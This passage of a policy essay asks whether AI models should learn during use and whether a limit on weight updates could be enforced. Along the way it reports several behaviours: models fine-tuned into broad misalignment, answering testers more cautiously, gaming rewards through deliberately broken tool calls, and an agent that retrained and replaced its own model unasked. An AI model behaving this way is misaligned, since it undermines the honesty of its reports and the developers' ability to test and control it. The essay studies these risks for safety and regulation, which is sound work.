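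Barez then imagines a CodeBot whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months it may know more about attacks, because security researchers discuss them with it for good reasons. It may also refuse less often, because most people who argue with a refusal are annoyed developers with a legitimate task, and learning to satisfy them teaches the model to give in. It may have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and to answer them more cautiously than other questions.

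All of this can happen without anyone attacking CodeBot. The example is hypothetical, though, and a model with fixed weights can also behave differently during testing if it learned to do so before release.

Retesting may not be enough for a model that learns all the time, because it may learn from the tests too and get better at passing them without getting safer. Stephanie Chan writes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current tests, and the reinforcement learning that developers use to shape a model's behavior, cost too much to repeat continually. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Cursor does test every update, but it has only one shared model that learns from everybody, which is much easier to keep up with than many copies that learn separately.

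Some checks, such as small programs that screen a model's replies, take little enough computing power to run all the time. Chan also suggests testing for consistency where the right answer may change. For example, traffic laws in 2030 may differ from those of 2025, but a self-driving car should obey them equally by day and by night. She says researchers have not yet applied such checks to models that keep learning, and doubts they would be enough.

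Barez proposes a bound on drift, with an automatic retest when a model moves too far from the version that passed. He would also like to look inside the network after each update and check that the parts responsible for refusing are still there, but existing tools for this describe a network whose weights don't change. A bound on drift also needs a measure of distance that tracks behaviour, and the fine-tuning experiments below suggest that the size of a weight change tracks it poorly.

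### Testing the path

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every change for every user. They propose testing the path a system takes as it learns. At any moment a system has a behavioural profile, made up of what it can do and what it tends to do. Evaluators would map the profiles it can reach before release, and forecast where each copy is heading afterwards:

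1. Evaluators put many copies of the system in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and give each one a long series of sessions. The inputs come from a script, from simulated users who react to the replies, or from the system's own choices.
2. Each copy gets feedback and learns from it in whatever way the finished product would.
3. At regular intervals the evaluators switch learning off and run ordinary tests of ability and safety on each copy.
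4. They use the records to train a monitor, a separate program that predicts a copy's future profile from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.
5. After release, the monitor watches real copies and warns when one is heading somewhere undesirable or becoming hard to predict.

Switching learning off in the third step deals with the worry that a model will learn from its own tests. One copy of CodeBot might spend six simulated months with web developers, another with security researchers, and a third with a user who keeps trying to wear down its refusals.

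Sampling can miss rare failures. If 300 copies finish and none turns out badly, evaluators can be about 95% confident that fewer than one copy in 100 would, because a true rate of 1% produces 300 clean runs only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). A rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 bad copies among a million that learn separately. The estimate also assumes that the simulated users resemble real ones.

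Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that small differences between copies of a model may grow until prediction fails, as they do in weather forecasting. If each update multiplied the gap between two copies by 1.1, the gap would be 117 times as large after 50 updates. With a factor of 0.9, less than 1% of it would remain. They therefore recommend update rules that shrink the gap.

The other obstacle is that a system may be able to settle into several different states. Every copy in the sandbox might settle into a harmless state, while some rare series of inputs leads to a harmful one, and an attacker would look for that series. Sandbox tests can reveal a harmful state but can't rule one out, however many runs end well.

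No one knows how serious these obstacles are for language models. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to find out, starting with today's systems. They cite one working example of such forecasting, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour will shift as evidence builds up within a session.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Small updates to a model sometimes cause large changes in unrelated behaviour, so ordinary tests can go out of date quickly. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that brought up goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" conversational style.

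In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant answers an ordinary request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as declaring that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. On a set of eight questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

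Betley and colleagues conclude from their control experiments that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but it did not start volunteering harmful advice. These results are somewhat reassuring about an agent that learns from its own work, since most of its mistakes would be honest ones. But an agent that was rewarded after hiding its failures would be learning from examples much like the ones that caused the effect.

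Later work has made the effect look less universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the original team found misaligned answers at a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, but 20% on eight chosen afterwards. They wrote 240 new prompts and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both of two training runs. Each has more than 200 billion weights.

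Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models on 13 training sets, measuring eight kinds of bad conduct, such as deception and discrimination. If a model shows some behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ after it, its score is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

so a rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.5, half of the worst possible increase. Averaged over behaviours and training sets, the scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the change.

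Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between the effect and model size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which might mean that developers have got better at preventing the problem. Qwen3.8-27B may instead have scored low because its design is unusual and the fine-tuning could not reach most of the parts that pass information between tokens. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.079 overall but 0.425 on deception, so a low average can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for some of its high score.

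Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid the effect by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-weight Qwen model through training and doubted that early stopping would work, because they could not cleanly separate its gains in skill from its misconduct. Schreiber and Goldstein examined seven training runs that had produced misaligned models, and in five they found an earlier checkpoint with at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. This is useful for a company that fine-tunes a model once and can compare checkpoints, but early stopping is not an option for a model that is meant to keep learning from its work every day.

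Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, came closer to repeated learning. They trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, which then resisted the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths match, the repaired model went bad again. They conclude that both the damage and the repair depend heavily on superficial features of the data, which makes either hard to predict.

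Repairing a model can also hide its misconduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three repairs that developers use in practice. The repairs reduced misconduct, but some of what remained appeared only when the prompt contained particular cues, so a retest without those cues would miss it.

Many of these experiments trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which rank-one additions were enough. A rule that allowed only small added weights would therefore limit how much a model could learn, but it would not ensure that the model's behavior stayed close to what testers saw.

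### Harmless lessons and lost refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later updates change the same weights that store this training. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), earlier researchers found that training on ten malicious examples can undo much of it, and that common datasets of harmless instructions also weaken it. The damage from harmless data is usually modest. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Rim and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%.

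Fine-tuning on some harmless data can weaken safety training much more. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get around audio models' safety training from single digits to as much as 87%.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the choice of data matters. The study trained three small open-weight models to respond helpfully to harmless requests that they tended to refuse by mistake. No example contained anything harmful, but afterwards the models complied with truly harmful requests far more often, because they had learned to refuse less in general. This happened only when the training had to overcome a strong tendency to refuse and the model could not fit the examples by relying on a superficial feature of the prompts.

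This is the best experimental support for one of Barez's scenarios. A user who argues with a mistaken refusal and gets a helpful answer produces the kind of example that Wang and colleagues constructed. In their experiments, such examples kept part of their effect even when mixed with ordinary harmless data. CodeBot's users would produce them more slowly, and nobody has measured how quickly they would weaken a model in use. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage compounds when developers adapt a model to one field after another, and proposes a method to prevent it.

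### Traits that pass through numbers

A company that lets its agents learn might filter what they learn from. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can still pick up traits from filtered data, an effect called subliminal learning. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a second copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

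A model can also pass on misaligned behavior through training data that seems unrelated to it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate numbers, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A fresh copy of the original GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. When the training data was correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for controls.

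Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why this is possible. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that says how the model's outputs on some input respond to a slight change in its weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one training step to close that gap, measured by squared error, its own weights change by

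Δ<sub>student</sub> = *η* *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ

and the overlap between the two changes is

Δ · Δ<sub>student</sub> = *η* ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

So whatever the input is about, the student almost always moves towards the teacher and never moves away from it. The argument depends on the two models sharing a starting point, and in the experiments the trait usually did not pass between models with different origins.

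Copies of one released model start from the same weights. If they learned separately and a company then trained them on one another's transcripts, a fault in one could spread to the others through text that looks harmless. On the available evidence, copies with fixed weights seem safe from this. When Cloud and colleagues put the same data into a model's context window instead of training on it, the preference did not transfer. Of the experiments here, this one most directly supports sharing experience as text.

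The effect's strength in practice is less certain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that in open-weight models the effect depends on the rank of the added weights and vanishes when training changes all the weights. It also depends on the prompt. One model that had acquired a preference for wolves named them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Even a fault specific to LoRA would matter, though, because LoRA is the cheapest way to give each customer personal weights.

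*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that number sequences can pass on more than a preference. Student models got better at counting letters, and in another test they acquired a hidden tendency to cheat, attempting to hack in 58% of episodes of a game. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that identified a hidden trait from the weights of nearly every student. The researchers had planted these traits, such as favourite animals, so they knew what to look for, but an inspector of a working agent would not.

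### Goals that might change on the job

In all these experiments, people chose the training data, whereas a model updated in use would learn from the data it met in its work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the effects might depend on how far an agent can drift from the tested version and whether people can read what it has learned. The worst case is unlimited drift in weights that people can't read.

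Before release, developers can leave out training tasks that encourage bad conduct. An agent whose weights kept changing after release would learn whatever its job rewards. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or salespeople who get better at manipulation. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. In a real product, Cursor's model learned to game its rewards by making deliberately broken tool calls, though there is no sign that its conduct changed outside its coding work. The experiments on emergent misalignment make it reasonable to worry that another model's conduct would change more broadly.

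Reflection may change an agent's values. An agent that must be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases where these conflict, and may respond by ranking one above the others. It may also change its mind about something its values depend on. The post gives the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity is less deep than people think, and then that caring only about one's own future makes little sense. An agent that learned continuously would carry such conclusions into all its later work. The post acknowledges that other researchers expect less reflection of this kind, and it reports no experiment in which a working agent's goals changed this way.

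Agents that share a memory or weight updates could pass values to one another. Something similar already happens indirectly when a chatbot in a certain persona encourages its user to share prompts online that bring out the same persona in other people's chats. The post repeats Alex Mallen's argument that an agent that wants lasting influence has a motive to shape later copies, so its values are most likely to spread. That is plausible, but the existing cases involve text that people pass on.

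Developers can now correct a model's conduct as their final change before release. If its weights kept updating in use, further training would always follow that correction, though the consequences are disputed. Auditors now test a model in thousands of invented scenarios, but they would struggle to invent months of connected memories like those a working agent builds up.

Letting models learn during use would also weaken the safeguard of leaving dangerous material out of the original training data, which the post calls the strongest current defence against malicious fine-tuning. The model could acquire the missing knowledge later. A company that sells fine-tuning can scan a customer's whole dataset first, but an attacker could feed a learning agent the same material one piece at a time.

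### What fixed weights leave open

An agent that learns only through text can also develop harmful behavior. *SEABench* (2026) tests agents that update their own memory, skills and working rules without changing their weights. It includes cases where a lesson from one task persists and causes harm in another task where it doesn't apply. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an experiment by Afonin and colleagues, in which bad medical or security examples in the context window alone led to misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time. Examples of insecure code did not have this effect.

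Drift of this kind could be gradual. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which agents with long-term memory moved well away from their original behaviour after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because real use may vary more or less than the simulation did. A busy agent would complete 1,000 interactions in days.

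Fixed weights also don't make a model behave the same way everywhere. Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving model behaved differently under two prompts with the same weights, and Betley and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. Testers of a frozen model still see only a small part of what it might do. Freezing the weights does help them, because any fault they find will still be there when they look again, and any fault found later was already present when they tested.

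The clearest practical difference is that a harmful note is easier to remove than a harmful weight update. Someone can delete the note, as easily as they could a confidential one. To undo the weight update, a company could return to an earlier checkpoint or discard a customer's added weights, but it would lose the useful lessons along with the bad one. With notes, a filter can also check what the agent kept, not only what it saw.

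This benefit comes more from storing what a model learns in readable form than from fixing its weights. The compressed memory blocks in *Cartridges* leave the weights unchanged, but they consist of numbers that people can't read directly. The LessWrong post expresses hope that such memories will be easier to interpret than weights, because each corresponds to particular text. Readable files carry a different risk, because they are easy to copy. An agent whose whole character is in a few text files could reproduce itself without anyone stealing any weights.

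### Faster correction

Continual learning might also improve alignment. Today, when an agent misbehaves in a situation its developers did not foresee, they usually add an instruction to its system prompt. The LessWrong post suggests that if the agent's weights could change in use, developers could immediately retrain it to handle such cases, which might work more reliably. They could also include a little training in good conduct in every update. An agent that remembered its past actions in detail could explain them better, provided it was honest. One commenter on the post added that what an agent chooses to remember may be a better sign of its values than what it says.

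According to the post, an agent that picks up skills quickly may not pick up good conduct as quickly. The evidence on fast repair is mixed. Zheng and colleagues restored almost all of a model's refusals with ten examples, but in Rao and colleagues' experiment, a repair that seemed lasting turned out to depend on the length of the answers. A developer who corrected an agent every night would have to check each morning that the correction had worked, both in the situation where the agent went wrong and in others, which is manageable with one shared model.

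## Whether a rule against updates could be written and kept

Anyone who wanted to turn Amodei's suggestion into a rule could start from existing law. US medical regulators have been working out since 2019 how to regulate software that keeps learning after they approve it, and the European Union's AI Act mentions such systems directly, though neither bans updates.

### Locked and adaptive medical devices

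The US Food and Drug Administration reviews most AI medical devices before companies may sell them. A company generally has to apply again if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works well for a scanner but badly for a program that retrains itself on each hospital's patients, because every round of learning could require another application.

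In its April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result whenever it gets the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so it might read the same scan differently after an update. The AI devices the FDA had authorised by then typically used locked algorithms.

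This definition does not fit language models well. A chatbot with fixed weights usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. If it also keeps notes, its behaviour changes with use. A regulator who borrowed the word "locked" would have to decide whether it applied to the weights or the whole product.

The 2019 paper proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in advance, in a document called a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, and a manufacturer with an approved plan can now make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the FDA reissued that guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

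1. A description of each intended change, including whether software or a person will make it and whether every copy of the device will get it.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks that the manufacturer sets beforehand.
3. An assessment of benefits and risks, which compares each changed version with the unchanged device and considers the changes together.

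The guidance also covers updates that software makes on its own, which the FDA calls continuous learning. A medical device may therefore legally update itself in use, as long as the FDA has approved the plan it follows. In a January 2025 webinar (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025), officials suggested setting clear boundaries for automatic updates and limiting plans to a few specific changes that a manufacturer can test. In one of their examples, the plan for an imaging system that highlights possible cancers allows retraining for speed if accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight into use, but a version for a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application because the plan does not cover it.

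*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had approved with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). No patient's data could be used in both the retraining and the test.

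Few manufacturers have used this freedom. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, looked for plans among AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found them for 43 of 794 devices (5.4%), according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). If both counts were right, only 15 devices authorised in 2023 and 2025 combined would have had plans, so the two teams probably selected or counted devices differently.

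Dabek and colleagues regard the low figure as a missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified. Some manufacturers may not want to update their devices. Having a plan does not make a device adaptive. Fibresolve, for example, is a locked device that its developers retrained and tested before releasing it again. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices on the market were still locked.

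The FDA can approve changes to a medical device in advance because the device has a stated use and a few measurements that show whether it still works. An agent that both writes code and reviews contracts has neither. The agency also has almost no experience with such systems. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, apparently none of which uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images.

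### The European rules

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or credit decisions, must show that it complies with the Act before selling it. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider defined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Act also requires providers of these systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased output.

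According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law does not specify how precisely a provider must define planned changes to its system. A provider might write that its system will adapt to new data to improve accuracy, which would cover almost any change. If a regulator instead demanded the exact training method and pass marks, few systems that learn from open-ended work would qualify.

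These provisions have not yet taken effect because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. It will be at least a year before anyone sees how European regulators treat a system that learns in use.

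Both regimes are closest in strength to a limit that allows scheduled and reviewed updates. The manufacturer decides whether to update but is asked to explain its plans first. A rule against any learning would be new.

### Laws written for finished models

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend examines what would happen to AI law if models learned in use. He points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 single out some models by the computing power used to train them, as a proxy for capability. A model that gained abilities in use could become dangerous without ever crossing the threshold. If every user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users, which he thinks could be the "nail in the coffin" for rules aimed at particular models.

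Some legal scholars would prefer to regulate the company that develops the model. Wilf-Townsend sees a problem with this too, because the company's conduct during development matters less if important changes happen later, while customers are using the model. He imagines a developer that carefully trains a model not to discriminate by race. A second firm adapts it for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent didn't intend the change and could hardly have detected it, and the developer, which knows how to test for discrimination, no longer controls the model.

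With fixed weights, the company that understands a model best usually also determines what it can do, so regulators know whom to hold responsible. This argument for the limit does not depend on any forecast about AI's goals. Wilf-Townsend does not propose a ban on updates, but he expects pressure for continuous monitoring of each user's copy, which would threaten privacy, or for rules on how developers let their models change.

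On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel argued that governments should avoid locking in safety rules now, because most proposals assume that a company trains a model, tests it and then deploys it. If a model updates every day, there is no separate stage before deployment at which to test it. He prefers inspections every month or quarter.

Inspections would catch problems that a single test before release cannot, but an inspector who visits once a quarter would see only one of what may be hundreds of versions of a model. Patel also assumes the updates will happen. If a limit prevented them, tests before release would remain useful. But the limit would be the sort of rule he worries about, written around one design and hard to repeal if that design turned out to be bad.

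### Four hundred and thirty releases

The first difficulty in drafting a limit is defining "release". Cursor's five-hour training loop could produce about 430 checkpoints in 90 days (90 × 24 ÷ 5), and each could have its own name and number. The four strengths of limit would affect that loop very differently.

| Strength of the limit | Effect on a five-hour loop | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| No change between releases | None, if every checkpoint counts as a release | A company can release as often as it likes |
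| Scheduled and reviewed updates | The loop slows to the pace of the review | Small losses can build up from one version to the next |
| Small bounded updates per customer | The loop is illegal, since it changes all the weights of a shared model | Many small updates can add up to a large one |
| Unrestricted updates | None | No rule to get round |

The limit that looks strictest on paper is therefore the easiest to satisfy. Lawmakers could strengthen it by requiring a minimum time between releases, but with a 90-day minimum, the model would still learn from its work four times a year. Developers would also want an exception for urgent fixes, and a company might label many fixes urgent.

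How well reviews of updates work depends heavily on which version reviewers compare each new one with. Suppose an update passes if the new version refuses dangerous requests at least 99.9% as often as the previous version. If each update used the whole allowance, the model would still refuse about 99% as often as the original after a dozen weekly updates, but only 65% as often after 430 (0.999<sup>430</sup> ≈ 0.65), despite passing every test. Comparing every version with the one that first passed would prevent this decline. The FDA's change plans already use the unchanged device as the baseline.

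A rule that limits the size of each update has the same weakness. A LoRA pair of rank 16 is small compared with the 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix it modifies. But if a company merges each pair into the main weights and starts another, 256 merges are enough in principle to turn the matrix into any other matrix of that size (256 × 16 = 4,096). At one merge every five hours, that takes about 53 days. The limit would have to cover the total change since the last full test, though the fine-tuning experiments suggest that even a small total change would not guarantee unchanged behaviour.

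A rule could instead restrict the source of training data, regardless of when training happens, for example by forbidding developers to train a released model on records of its own work. This is closer to what worries Amodei, but it would be very hard to enforce. Developers could have a model rewrite last week's difficult requests as invented practice tasks and train on those. Reinforcement learning always trains a model on its own attempts, so an inspector would have to establish where each task came from.

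A rule could also depend on how long a change lasts. A ban on any weight change would forbid test-time training, whose changes disappear at the end of each document, but allow the lasting memory blocks in *Cartridges*. *Perspectives on Continual Learning* reproduces a comment by the economist Samuel Hammond that the keys and values a model stores as it reads can themselves count as a form of fast weight update. Dherin and colleagues' theorem about context and weight changes points to the same conclusion. A law that treated stored context and weight changes differently would therefore make a distinction that has no mathematical counterpart.

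The most workable line between a release and continual learning is probably the time that testing takes. If a developer's safety tests take two weeks, monthly updates would count as releases. Updates every five hours would count as continual learning, because most versions would reach users after only quick automatic checks. The line would move as testing got faster, which would give companies a reason to speed up their tests. Some would do so by making the tests worse, so someone outside the company would have to choose the tests.

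### Checking the weights from outside

If lawmakers required a model's weights to stay fixed for at least 90 days, outsiders would need a way to tell whether the weights had changed sooner. Cryptography offers a stronger check than the FDA's system, which relies largely on manufacturers documenting their own changes.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A company could publish the fingerprint without revealing anything useful about the weights. Composer's weights take up about a terabyte, so a computer reading a gigabyte a second could fingerprint them in about 17 minutes.

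A matching fingerprint proves that the company still has the tested file, but the company could keep that file on a shelf and serve something else. To connect the fingerprint with the answers users get, the server needs attested hardware, meaning a processor that can sign statements about the software it is running. The check would work like this:

1. A reviewer tests the model and records the fingerprint of its weights, along with the fingerprint of the program that will run it.
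2. When a server starts, its processor measures the program before running it.
3. The program fingerprints the weights as it loads them, and stops if they do not match.
4. The reviewer sends the server a random number. The processor signs a message that contains this number and both fingerprints, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
5. The reviewer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. The random number shows that the server did not replay an old message.

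The reviewer also has to read the program, because a program could load the right weights and then alter them in memory. If the program contains no code for changing weights, and the processor confirms that it is running that program, the weights should not change.

A fingerprint check covers only the servers that the company presents. To cover the others, a reviewer would need every user's software to require a signed message before accepting a reply. The check also covers only the files that have been fingerprinted. A pair of LoRA matrices, a compressed memory block or a folder of notes could sit in a separate file and change every hour while the main weights stayed the same. Companies also serve one model in several number formats to suit different chips, and each format has its own fingerprint.

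The chips are also a weak point. Attested hardware mainly protects a customer's data from someone else's software, but here the company being checked owns the machine. Researchers with physical access have extracted secret keys from processors of this kind, and an AI company would have physical access to all of its own. A reviewer could make cheating slow and expensive with random visits and sealed equipment, but then the check would no longer be one that anyone could run remotely.

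A reviewer could test a model through its ordinary interface, without access to the hardware, by sending the same prompts every week and checking whether the pattern of answers had shifted. But answers vary by chance, and according to Anthropic's documentation, changes in the surrounding software can alter them slightly even when the weights stay the same. Detecting small shifts also takes a lot of data, for example about 2,300 answers from each version to tell reliably whether the rate of some bad behaviour has risen from 1% to 2%. Such tests can raise a suspicion that somebody then investigates with fingerprints.

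A fingerprint of a new model's weights doesn't show where the model came from. When the company releases its next version on day 91, the check confirms only that the weights have changed, as expected. Outsiders could therefore verify a rule about when weights change much more easily than a rule about what data the weights are trained on.

### Ways round the limit

**Notes and other memory.** The most obvious way around a rule against weight updates is to let agents learn outside the weights, which Amodei's suggestion already allows. Several people in the field think this will be enough. In February 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that he expected continual learning to be "solved primarily via skills and context", and to be good enough within the year. The policy writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6, while planning one project, noticed that Ball had had trouble preparing a dataset for another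 two months earlier, and took this into account. He compared this to what an engineer learns over weeks or months on a job.

If they are right, companies would have little reason to break the rule. But the rule might push developers towards memory that legally counts as notes yet works like weights, such as stored blocks of numbers that nobody can read. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to extend the rule to unreadable memory and exempt plain text.

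A limit that covered models used only inside a company would have to distinguish using a model from experimenting on it, and in an AI laboratory these are often the same activity. When developers train a research agent on the result of an experiment it ran, they are both testing a learning method and updating a model in use. Signed messages from servers would not help enforce the limit, because outsiders never receive replies from internal models. Enforcement would depend on records, inspectors inside the company and employees willing to report violations.

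Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release. Researchers developed many of the methods for updating weights on such models, some of which are small enough for a hobbyist to run at home. An AI agent can also break the limit. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, found that a coding agent given a routine maintenance task could retrain and replace the open-weight model it ran on, although nobody had asked it to.

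Lawmakers could still regulate companies that sell services built on open-weight models, and could hold users responsible for what their retrained copies do. Wilf-Townsend warns that some of those users would be hard to find and others would have no money to pay damages. *Angles of Attack for Continual Learning Safety* adds that if open-source developers released learning agents substantially more capable than the limited ones, they would put pressure on the companies that had complied. That danger depends on an open-weight agent gaining enough from practice to overtake better models with fixed weights, and no experiment has yet shown gains of that size.

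### Who gains by breaking it

Patel expects learning from customers to favor whoever is already ahead. The best model attracts the most users and the hardest work, and their feedback improves it and extends its lead. The leading companies, whose cooperation would matter most to a limit on updates, would then lose the most from it, while a company in third place might welcome it.

Learning from customers would at least be hard to hide, because the improvement is the selling point. If a supplier advertised an assistant that gets better at a customer's job every week, rivals could report the violation. Updates to a model used only inside the company would be easier to hide. The company loses nothing by keeping them secret, and a better research agent helps it build every later model.

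In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the series that includes the LessWrong post on safety and alignment, Subramani, Arike and colleagues consider it almost inevitable that highly capable AI systems will be strong continual learners. They reason that AI companies want to automate AI research, which includes finding better ways for agents to learn after release. Agents that could do this research would therefore also improve their successors' learning. To prevent this, the companies would have to stop the agents from working on one of the most useful problems available.

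This is a good argument about where the effort will go, but it doesn't show whether weights will change in use. Subramani and colleagues also count lasting changes to an agent's notes, tools and surrounding software as continual learning. They think some parts of strong learning probably require weight updates, but an agent with fixed weights and very good notes would fulfil much of their prediction. They also acknowledge that an agent might get its lasting updates mainly before deployment, which is roughly what a limit would require.

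Subramani and colleagues also surveyed AI safety researchers and got ten replies, one of which they used only privately. Five of the seven who answered thought it less than 50% likely that agents of this kind would be widespread within three years. But four of six thought it more than 50% likely that the first transformative AI, defined as AI able to do the work of most full-time jobs or earn more than half of the world's wages, would be a continual learner. The survey's most useful result is the disagreement among respondents, whose answers to each of the three forecasting questions were spread over 70 percentage points. Subramani and colleagues call the survey "fairly low-effort", and with so few answers, one different response could turn a majority into a tie.

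In a written answer, one respondent suggested that companies have held back from letting models learn in use because they can't control what users write, and so can't control what a model would become. If so, companies are already limiting updates to some extent without a rule. Another respondent thought that agents that learn would spread through the economy much faster, making AI companies more profitable and a pause politically harder. A limit would then be easier to adopt before such products exist than afterwards, when customers would have something to lose.

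Forecasts by well-known researchers differ just as much. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said in December 2025 that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, no leading company has announced a solution. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to work through the problems holding agents back, including continual learning. A limit adopted now might have no downside for ten years, or it might start to have one next spring.

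A treaty would face all these problems across borders, though Amodei thought one was at least not doomed from the start. Each government would have to believe that the others' laboratories were not training internal agents on their own work. From outside, a data centre updating a released model looks like one training the next model. Inspectors would need access to training records, which are among these companies' most valuable secrets. A treaty limited to products on sale would be easier to check but would not cover internal use, which governments might fear most.

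### What would make it last longer

The limit would last longest if companies gave up little by obeying it. Hammond thinks that as long as companies keep releasing better models every few months, they may not gain much from true continual learning beyond what models can learn in context. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a company that trains local lessons into one model has to start again with the next or stay a version behind. Both reasons weaken if releases slow down or developers find an easy way to carry lessons from one model to the next.

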